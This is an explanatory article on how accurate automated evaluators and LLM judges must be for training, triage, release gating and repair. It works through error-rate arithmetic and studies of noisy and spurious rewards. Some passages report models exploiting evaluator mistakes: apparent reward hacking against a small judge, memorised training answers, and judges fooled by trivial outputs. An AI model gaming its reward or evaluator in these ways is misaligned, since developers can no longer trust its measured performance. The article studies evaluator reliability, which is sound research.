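# How good an automated evaluator must be for training, human review, release and repair

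## What automated evaluators are used for and how their quality is measured

An automated evaluator is an automatic procedure that scores an AI system's output or decides whether to accept it. Examples include a short program that compares a model's final answer with an answer key and a language model that grades essays. Developers rely on evaluators because current AI systems produce far more text, code and mathematics than people can read. Every evaluator makes mistakes, and how much a mistake matters depends on how people use the verdict. An evaluator that gets one verdict in ten wrong can be adequate for training a model but still do badly at finding the few dangerous answers in a large batch.

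### Kinds of evaluator

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups evaluators by how they check. Answer checkers extract the final answer from a response and test whether it equals a reference answer. Execution-based checkers run the output. For example, a test suite runs a program on chosen inputs, and the proof checker Lean verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. Model-based evaluators, usually called judges, are language models. Learned metrics, common in machine translation, are models trained on human ratings to produce a quality score.

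Each kind of evaluator has typical failures. An answer checker may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A test suite can pass a program that breaks on an untested input. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not capture the problem its author intended. Judges can approve an answer consisting of a single colon.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, treats all of these as stand-ins for what the user wants. The team says an evaluator should be practical to run at scale, reflect the user's real intent, and stay reliable when a model is trained against it. Test suites are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of the user's intent. Judges cover more of it but are easier to exploit. Expert reviewers do well on both counts, but there are never enough of them.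 The team's procedure for building tests from real bug fixes shows why test suites can miss much of the intent. It keeps a test suite only if the suite fails on the code before the fix and passes on the code after it. This guarantees that the tests react to the fix, but not that they check what the written task asks for.

### Rubrics

When a judge only rates an output from 1 to 10, nobody can check the basis for the number. A rubric, an idea from school assessment, replaces the single rating with a list of separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: the criteria are explicit, they stand in a stated relation to each other, each is a separate unit, and an evaluator can check each one independently and reproducibly. Some rubrics ask for a graded score on each dimension, while others, which the survey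 calls atomic, reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

Medicine supplies a convenient example. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench* documentation describes a medical benchmark with more than 48,000 rubric criteria, and its sample conversation opens with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin; she is afraid of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. Suppose a company runs a health chatbot that receives this question, and grades the replies with an invented rubric of four criteria:

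| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Explains the signs of low blood sugar and what to do about them | +5 |
| Responds to the fear of needles | +3 |
| Suggests raising both worries with her doctor | +2 |
| Advises her to put off insulin on her own | −5 |

The negative weight marks a pitfall, one of the four categories in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), next to essential, important and optional criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that turns the yes-or-no verdicts into one number between 0 and 1: add the weights of the good things the answer does and the sizes of the weights of the bad things it avoids, then divide by the sum of all the sizes, here 15. A reply that skips the needles but does everything else right scores (5 + 2 + 5) / 15 = 0.80. A reply that covers all three good points and then tells her to put off the insulin scores 10 /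 15 = 0.67. As a reward, 0.67 does its job, because it is lower than 0.80. As grounds for sending that reply to a patient it is terrible. (An empty reply gets 0.33, for avoiding the pitfall.)

### Four uses

The company can use this rubric judge in four ways. In *training*, the chatbot writes several replies to the woman's question, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. No patient sees these replies. One wrong score shifts the chatbot slightly in the wrong direction.

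In *triage*, the judge selects which of the chatbot's replies the company's nurses read. The chatbot is already in service and answers thousands of questions a day, but the nurses can read only a few hundred of the replies. An error either wastes a nurse's time or leaves a bad reply unread.

*Gating* uses the judge to control what reaches the public. The judge may block a single reply, or its scores may determine whether a new version of the chatbot replaces the old one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends evaluations for this purpose because they reveal problems before users encounter them.

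*Repair* means correcting the failed reply. It depends on localisation, which means identifying the part of the output that caused the failure. A score such as 0.80 is not enough, because the chatbot needs a specific criticism to work on, such as "fails to respond to the fear of needles". Yan's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes an early instance, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises a harmful response and writes a less harmful one, which becomes training material.

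### Measuring an evaluator

In the simplest case, every output is either good or bad, and the evaluator accepts or flags it. Two rates then describe the evaluator. The true-accept rate *t* is the share of good outputs it accepts, and the false-accept rate *f* is the share of bad outputs it accepts. (Statisticians call *t* the sensitivity and 1 − *f* the specificity.) Measuring these rates requires comparing the evaluator's decisions with hand labels on a sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge that decided whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so *t* = 0.871 and *f* = 0.032. The study then applied these rates to about 65,000 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, a type missing from the labelled sample. The paper describes this transfer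 as plausible but untested.

Measured values of *t* and *f* vary widely. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured a rule-based checker at *t* = 0.896 and *f* = 0, and a language model doing the same job at *t* = 0.838 and *f* = 0.336. Models can also be strict. One learned reward model in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

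Many evaluators give a score instead of a verdict, and the operator picks a threshold above which an output passes. Each threshold has its own *t* and *f*. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds as the chance that a random good output scores above a random bad one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means perfect separation. An evaluator is calibrated if its probabilities match how often outputs are good, so about 80% of the outputs it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be good. Halving every probability would make a calibrated evaluator miscalibrated but wouldn't change its AUC, because the outputs would stay in the same order.

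*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) shows that AUC can leave out a lot about a judge's quality. The researchers had four judges estimate the probability that programs from a coding contest would pass, then compared the estimates with the official results. Claude reached an AUC of 0.70 and Gemini 0.77, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. But when the researchers planted single defects in accepted programs, Claude was clearly better than Gemini at noticing them (0.84 against 0.75). The judges also used very few distinct probabilities, in one case only 8. As few as 6 of 99 possible thresholds therefore made any difference, so an operator may be unable to make a gate only slightly stricter.

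Ranking correlation compares the order in which an evaluator places outputs, or whole systems, with the order people give them. The common versions, Spearman's and Kendall's, run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Yan is sceptical of these figures because they don't show how many bad responses an evaluator catches. In one of Yan's examples, now an old one, GPT-3.5 matched human ratings of summaries better than earlier metrics did, with Spearman correlations of 0.27 to 0.46. It recognised over 95% of the summaries that were faithful to their source but only 30 to 60% of the unfaithful ones, so as a gate it would have passed 40 to 70% of the unfaithful summaries (*f* between 0.4 and 0.7).

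### When bad outputs are rare

None of these measures includes the base rate, the share of all outputs that are bad. Suppose the chatbot sends 10,000 replies, 2% of which are bad, and the evaluator has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 8,820 | 20 | 8,840 |
| Flagged | 980 | 180 | 1,160 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The evaluator flags 1,160 replies, and only 180 of them, 15.5%, are bad. This share is the precision of its flags. It is low because good replies outnumber bad ones 49 to 1, so that a tenth of the good ones is a much bigger pile than nine tenths of the bad ones. With 20% bad replies, the same evaluator would have a precision of 69%. With 0.1%, it would be under 1%. (Some papers compute precision over acceptances instead. By that definition this evaluator stands at 99.8%, so it pays to check which one a paper means.)

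The evaluator works fairly well for triage. A nurse who reads the flagged replies finds a bad one about every six or seven replies, compared with one in fifty in a random sample. Whether 1,160 flagged replies are too many to review depends on the number of nurses. Used as a gate, the evaluator would cut the share of bad replies among those reaching patients from 2% to 0.23%, but it would also hold back 980 good replies, and 20 patients would still get a bad one. Automatic repair would start from the same flagged replies, more than five in six of which have nothing wrong with them, and rewriting those may well make them worse.

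### The same evaluator as a reward

Many developers now train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model in training, known as the policy, writes a group of answers to one question (64 in that work), and an evaluator gives each a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026)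 points out that this happens with questions that are too easy or too hard for the policy. *DAPO* (2025) therefore discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups whose rewards differ. Adding this step to its other changes raised the trained model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

GRPO uses the difference between answers, so the base rate does far less damage. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a good answer earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.1. The gap is *t* − *f* = 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect evaluator. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that, in a simplified model of GRPO, the average advantage of good answers over bad ones is (*t* − *f*)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are good, that comes to 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, compared with 2 for a perfect evaluator. The policy improves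 if *t* exceeds *f*, drifts if they are equal, and gets worse if *f* is larger. The derivation assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is good or bad, and researchers have since tested it by deliberately corrupting rewards.

Suppose all eight replies in a group are good. A perfect evaluator gives them all 1 and the policy learns nothing, as it should. Our evaluator accepts all eight only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). In nearly all other cases it rejects some but not all of them, and training pushes the policy away from the good replies it rejected. Because these rejections are random, their effects largely cancel over thousands of groups. If the evaluator always rejected good replies that mention a particular drug, the effects would add up, and the chatbot would stop mentioning the drug.

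### Comparing two versions

Gating often means choosing between versions of a system, and the usual method is to see which one the evaluator accepts more often. Let *q* be the true share of good outputs. The evaluator accepts a fraction *t* of those, which contributes *tq*, and a fraction *f* of the rest, which contributes *f*(1 − *q*). The observed acceptance rate is therefore

*tq* + *f*(1 − *q*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*q*.

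Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this equation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* to show that raw judge scores are biased. The scores are too high for poor systems, which produce many bad outputs that the judge can wrongly accept, and too low for excellent ones. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, they switch from too high to too low at *q* = 0.5. Anyone who knows both rates can correct the bias by subtracting *f* from the observed rate and dividing by *t* − *f*, which gives *q*. This method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests.

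However, the correction works only if the judge flags some failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. According to the paper, if such a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate could be almost anything, and only independent human labels can narrow it down.

An evaluator whose absolute scores are wrong can still rank two systems correctly. Suppose the new version of the chatbot gives good replies 98% of the time and the old one 96%. If *t* and *f* are the same for both, the evaluator accepts 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.884 of the new version's replies and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.868 of the old one's. Both figures are far too low and the gap has shrunk from 0.020 to 0.016, but the order is right, as it would be for any evaluator with *t* greater than *f*. In a small sample, the old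 version can still score higher by chance. This happens about one time in seven with 1,000 replies from each version, and less than one time in a thousand with 10,000. Anthropic advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few that people grade by hand, which is sound advice when the evaluator's errors are equally likely for both versions, as they are here.

Now suppose the evaluator is slightly biased towards the old version's style and accepts that version's good replies at a rate of 0.93 instead of 0.90. The old version's acceptance rate becomes 0.93 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.897, which puts it ahead of the better version. A rate of 0.92 would also have reversed the ranking. More data makes the wrong ranking more likely. At 0.93, the better version still comes out ahead by chance 18% of the time with 1,000 replies from each version, but only about once in 500 with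 10,000.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen and another 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*t* − *f* was 0.09 and 0.18) than they were with Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). Correcting the scores with one pair of rates for both models increased the error, leaving Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. Fiedler recommends measuring *t* − *f* separately for each model and distrusting the comparison if the values differ. This check detects the problem in biology but would have missed it on the mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied and the values did not differ significantly,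 yet both judges still put Gemma about 4 points behind.

### Which errors average out

Whether an evaluator is good enough for a use depends on how its errors affect the outcome. In training, each verdict is one of very many and has only a small effect. A comparison of versions also adds up thousands of verdicts, although the total determines a single decision. When a gate passes one reply to one patient, the verdict is not averaged with others, so the 20 bad replies in the table get through however the evaluator judged the other 9,980.

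How good an evaluator must be depends as much on whether its errors are random or systematic as on how often they occur. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among good outputs or among bad ones, it is equally likely whatever the output looks like, and systematic if it depends on some property such as format or a keyword. Overall error rates don't distinguish the two. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that were too lenient but still separated right from wrong on average. It found that close to half of the reward they wrongly gave went to solutions with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that an analyst could have predicted.

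Patterns in evaluators' errors also limit how much a second evaluator can improve a gate. If the company adds one with the same *t* and *f*, sends only the replies that both accept, and the two err independently, the number of bad replies that get through falls from 20 to 2, but 19% of the good replies are held back. If both miss the same bad replies, the number stays at 20. Judges tend to make the same errors. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

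## Training a coding model on deliberately corrupted test results

To find out how many wrong verdicts a model can receive and still learn, researchers need an evaluator whose errors they control. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran ordinary software tests correctly, then flipped some of the results before passing them to the training algorithm.

The researchers trained on 374 problems from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a set of short programming exercises with three tests each. They measured progress on 90 other problems, the validation set, using only uncorrupted tests. Most runs trained Qwen3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 answers per problem. An answer's reward was the share of the three tests it passed, but an answer without a code block got −0.25, and the team never corrupted this penalty. Qwen3 8B scored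 0.487 on the validation set before training and 0.890 after training on clean results.

Running three tests on each of 16 answers gives a grid of 48 passes and fails. The team flipped entries in four patterns, all of which gave each entry the same chance *p* of being wrong. Single-test noise flips each entry independently. Whole-answer noise flips all three results for an answer together. Shared-test noise flips one test's results for all 16 answers together. Whole-group noise flips the entire grid or leaves it unchanged. The team drew new errors each time a problem came up again, so no problem had a permanently broken test.

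### Whole-group noise

The team tested whole-group noise most thoroughly, with three to six runs at each rate. The scores below are averages over two late checkpoints.

| Flip rate | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 15% | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
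| 25% | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss is under one point with up to 20% noise, and two points at 30%. The intervals are wide enough that the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points, and they reflect only the variation between training runs, all scored on the same 90 problems. When the team compared each run's best checkpoint instead, the losses at 25% and 30% were statistically significant before any correction for multiple comparisons, so a small real loss at those rates is likely. The loss is clear from 40% noise upward. At 40%, the model solved 75.6% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 81.4% for the model trained on clean results, although both could solve 89.4% when given 16 attempts at each problem.

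The evidence from other models is more limited. GLM4 9B, from a different developer, ended slightly higher with 10% noise than without (0.895 against 0.884). Llama 3.1 8B did badly even with clean rewards, falling from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505, so its noisy runs are little help in judging the effect of noise. The team also trained Qwen3 8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with clean rewards and to 0.603 with 30% noise, in one run each. Clean rewards added only six points, so there was little improvement for noise to reduce.

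### Why inverted groups do so little damage

The explanation lies in GRPO's advantage formula, *A* = (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is an answer's reward and *m* and *s* are the group's mean and standard deviation. Inverting the grid changes *r* to 1 − *r* and *m* to 1 − *m*. The spread *s* stays the same, because the rewards are only mirrored. The new advantage is therefore

((1 − *r*) − (1 − *m*))/*s* = −(*r* − *m*)/*s* = −*A*.

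Training receives *A* with probability 1 − *p* and −*A* with probability *p*, so the average advantage is (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*. With 20% noise, the average is three fifths of the clean advantage and still has the correct sign. At 40% it is one fifth, and at 50% it is zero. The factor 1 − 2*p* is the *t* − *f* that governs Rad and colleagues' simplified model, since here *t* = 1 − *p* and *f* = *p*.

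This derivation assumes that every answer in the group contains code, because the penalty for missing code doesn't flip. It also leaves out clipping. GRPO makes several updates (eight in these runs) from each batch of answers, and clipping removes the incentive to push the probability of a token, a word or piece of a word, outside a set range. Here the range was 0.8 to 1.28 times the token's probability when the model wrote the answer. If a token has already reached 1.5 times that probability, a positive advantage no longer affects it, but a negative one still pushes it down at full strength. A correct verdict and an inverted one therefore don't fully cancel, and Plesner and colleagues show that the remaining effect pulls probabilities back towards the range, even at *p* = 0.5. The (1 − 2*p*) result is exact for the gradient within the range, where every token starts, but it doesn't directly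 give the size of the model's steps, because the optimiser rescales gradients before applying them.

### Why the pattern matters

The team compared all four patterns at a flip rate of 10%. These are the best validation scores in each case:

| Pattern | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| Shared test | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Whole answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
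| Single test | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Noise that affects all the answers in a group alike lowers performance by about a point, compared with three to five points when it affects each answer separately. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, but the ordering is the same in both models.

The average reward can't explain the difference, because under every pattern an answer with a clean reward of *r* receives *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*r* on average. But GRPO normalises each group after the errors have occurred, which can magnify them. Suppose all 16 answers are right. Whole-group noise turns every reward into 0, and shared-test noise might turn every reward into 2/3, so the rewards remain tied and do no harm. But if whole-answer noise flips the reward of just one answer, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87, and training pushes the model strongly away from a good program, as it did with the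 wrongly rejected chatbot replies. At a flip rate of 10%, 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one such error, and all-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

Shared-test noise is even milder than whole-group noise when every answer passes all three tests or none. Flipping one test lowers the good answers' scores to 2/3 and raises the bad answers' scores to 1/3, and normalisation then restores the clean advantages exactly. The bad answers score higher only when at least two of the three tests flip, which happens 2.8% of the time at this rate. Plesner and colleagues say the algebra gives a reason to study the pattern of noise but doesn't prove which pattern trains the better model.

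Real errors are often shared within a group of answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight such answers. But in the experiment, the results for a whole group can be inverted on one pass and correct for the same problem on the next, which doesn't happen with an ordinary evaluator. A broken test stays broken between passes, and the experiment leaves out errors that persist on particular kinds of question.

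### False accepts and false rejects

Most evaluators make one kind of error more often than the other, so the team varied the false-reject rate (1 − *t*) and the false-accept rate *f* separately. They used whole-group errors and essentially one run per setting. The table gives the peak scores.

| False-reject rate | *f* = 5% | *f* = 15% | *f* = 30% | *f* = 40% | *f* = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
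| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

This table can't show which kind of error is worse. For each group, the program independently chose at random whether to turn every pass into a fail, with probability *a*, and whether to turn every fail into a pass, with probability *b*. If it did both, the grid was inverted. If it did only one, all the rewards were tied and the group provided no training signal about correctness. The group therefore keeps its clean advantages with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), has them reversed with probability *ab*, and loses them otherwise. Swapping *a* and *b* changes none of these probabilities, so each cell is practically a repeat of its mirror image across the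 diagonal. These pairs differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives some idea of how much chance affects a single run's score.

Gupta and Joshi cite this study as advising developers to put precision first, meaning few false accepts, but the algebra shows that the study doesn't support that advice. Their survey also reports a more suitable comparison from Rad and colleagues. With *t* − *f* fixed at 0.3, a coding model scored 16.0 when false rejects dominated and 14.6 when false accepts dominated. It scored 20.8 with clean rewards.

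The bottom right cell is the most revealing. With both rates at 50%, the tests carry no information on average, yet the model peaked at 0.781, far above the 0.487 it started from. The uncorrupted penalty for missing code is the likeliest cause. Early in training, many answers ran out of space before they reached any code, and a model that learns to finish its answers will score higher without programming any better. The tests themselves may then have contributed as little as 12 of the 41 points that clean training gained. That would make a two-point loss at 30% noise look rather less negligible. (Whole-group noise at 50%, which inverts groups twice as often, peaked at only 0.599 on average, so the tests' share may well be larger.)

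### Replacing the tests with a judge

Unlike random flips, a judge's mistakes depend on what it reads, so the team replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass, without running it. Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.871 when trained on the verdicts of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

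Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, so a high true-accept rate was clearly not enough. The smaller judge's acceptances were less often correct, which suggests that false accepts caused the harm, but the comparison can't establish this. The judges differ both in how often they err and in which programs they misjudge. The team measured each judge on answers from the model trained with that judge, and a judge's precision falls when its model writes fewer correct programs, even if the judge hasn't changed. Each result also comes from a single run. The growing gap between the small judge's scores and the true ones looks like reward hacking, but the judge scored training problems while the tests scored validation problems, and the team identified no trick that the model had learned.

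### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward can also be accurate and still train a model poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies learned reward models, which score each answer on a continuous scale. It defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so the paper measures this separately as reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled from the policy.

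When variance is low, the likely answers score nearly the same, and the training objective is almost flat. The paper proves that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one language model's answers well but barely separate another's.

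To test this, they trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, and used a strong reward model in place of human preferences as the true reward. They then shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate but lowered its variance to 0.111. The policy improved more slowly when trained on this reward than on reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of its answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.314 and 0.630. Across the rewards they tried, the improvement in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The advantage of the less accurate rewards is temporary, because with longer training the true reward levels off sooner and may fall as the policy exploits their mistakes.

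These experiments used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would restore gaps that had shrunk evenly within a group, but it can't separate answers with identical scores, which coarse rubrics often produce. The spread of scores matters only in training. Razin and colleagues prove that when an evaluator picks the best of several finished answers, perfect ranking is optimal however small the gaps.

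### Which models tolerate bad rewards

How much noise training can tolerate also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards inverted on only 30%, where *t* − *f* is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

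In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by replacing the correct answers to a chosen share of training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. With 30% of the answers wrong, most models performed about as well as they did when trained on correct answers. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models deteriorated in those subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

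The models that coped worst were the ones that learned their training problems fastest. Given only eight problems, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's training reward also rose about as quickly with corrupted keys as with clean ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Its answers differed from one another more than Qwen's did, but when a judge checked its correct mathematics answers, the reasoning often did not support the conclusions.

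Rahman and colleagues then tried to repair a Llama model before reinforcement learning. They gave it further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuned it on solutions with the reasoning written out. After both steps, the model improved during reinforcement learning even with 70% of the answer keys wrong. Fine-tuning without the extra pretraining gave no meaningful improvement at that noise level. The two steps together clearly helped this model, but they changed far more than whether its reasoning supports its answers, so the evidence for the proposed cause is weaker.

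### The dispute over spurious rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards that had little or no connection to correctness. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, 24.1 when the answer key consisted of wrong answers, 13.8 when any answer in the required format earned a reward, and 21.4 when a coin flip decided the reward. Most of these gains disappeared with Llama and OLMo models.

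A coin flip has *t* = *f*, so by the earlier analysis training on it should teach the model nothing. Shao and colleagues argue that the improvement came from habits Qwen already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it had no means of running it, and these solutions were right much more often than the others. Training on spurious rewards raised the share to over 90%. They attribute the effect of coin flips to clipping, which treats positive and negative advantages asymmetrically and so can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, the model no longer improved reliably. They could also get much of the improvement without training. Making the model begin by announcing that it would use Python added 15 points, and their post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt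 unrelated to mathematics. A starting score that a change of prompt can raise this much is a poor baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu put Shao and colleagues' paper first in a list of reinforcement-learning results whose baselines they question, and argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, disputed the claim about wrong answer keys. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check, in which GPT-5 Pro found alternative solutions and GPT-5 compared answers, they removed 16.4% of the data. Training on the rest left Qwen2.5-Math-7B 9 points below clean training on MATH-500, about the same as rewarding the format alone. The model also solved fewer problems than it had before training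 when it was given several attempts at each.

This is a strong reply on wrong answer keys, but it doesn't settle the coin-flip result. Zhu and Kang tested "random annotations", which left the model worse than before training, but these were answer keys filled with random numbers. Such a key rejects nearly every answer and is wrong in the same way each time, whereas a new coin flip for each answer rewards half of them at random.

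Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards gave steady improvement, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments on data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved. Shao and colleagues write in their revised abstract that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", so there is now little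 disagreement about whether such training makes the model more capable.

Despite their contrasting titles, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive* report similar losses at low error rates. With 10% of the answer keys wrong, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points, within the interval Plesner and colleagues give for 10% whole-group noise. The larger losses came from permanent errors at higher rates. In BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, Zhu and Kang found mistakes in 372 of 600 sampled training examples. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

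## Training on judges whose errors follow a pattern

A judge's errors tend to recur, unlike the random flips in the coding experiment. A judge that rejects correct answers about obscure places will probably keep rejecting them. How much harm this does depends on what the model being trained carries over from its training questions to new ones.

### Learning when to say "I don't know"

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the evaluator accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. In each of the 814 runs, they trained a model with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The evaluators included an answer key, five open judges of roughly the models' size, the much stronger Claude Sonnet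 5.5, and artificial evaluators whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

Suppose seven of the eight answers in a group give Belgrade as the capital of Yugoslavia and the eighth is "I don't know". If the judge accepts Belgrade, the advantages are 0.38 for each Belgrade answer and −2.65 for "I don't know". If it rejects Belgrade, the signs reverse, and training pushes the model strongly towards declining to answer.

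The judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. With the threshold at 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models it trained learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only a chosen share of the answers, which was 35% at the strictest setting. On PopQA, the question set behind most of the results below, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts only 35% of them must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58% of the right ones. For example, the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it at the 35% setting because it accepted only answers above 0.98.

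### Errors about single answers

The models learned the wrong answers that their judge rewarded, but mostly only for the questions they were trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. One artificial evaluator accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash, which is an effectively random number computed from the question and the answer. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of its models' wrong answers on training questions and 35 to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

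More surprisingly, the models hardly picked up correct verdicts about single answers either. As a baseline, the researchers sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and had it refuse the same number of questions as the trained model, choosing those where the samples agreed least. On a scale that gives 100 for a right answer, 50 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it. Training had taught the models to do in one answer what they could already do by voting over 32 samples. The extra knowledge in a good evaluator corrected about one answer in a hundred.

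### Twelve verdicts about former capitals

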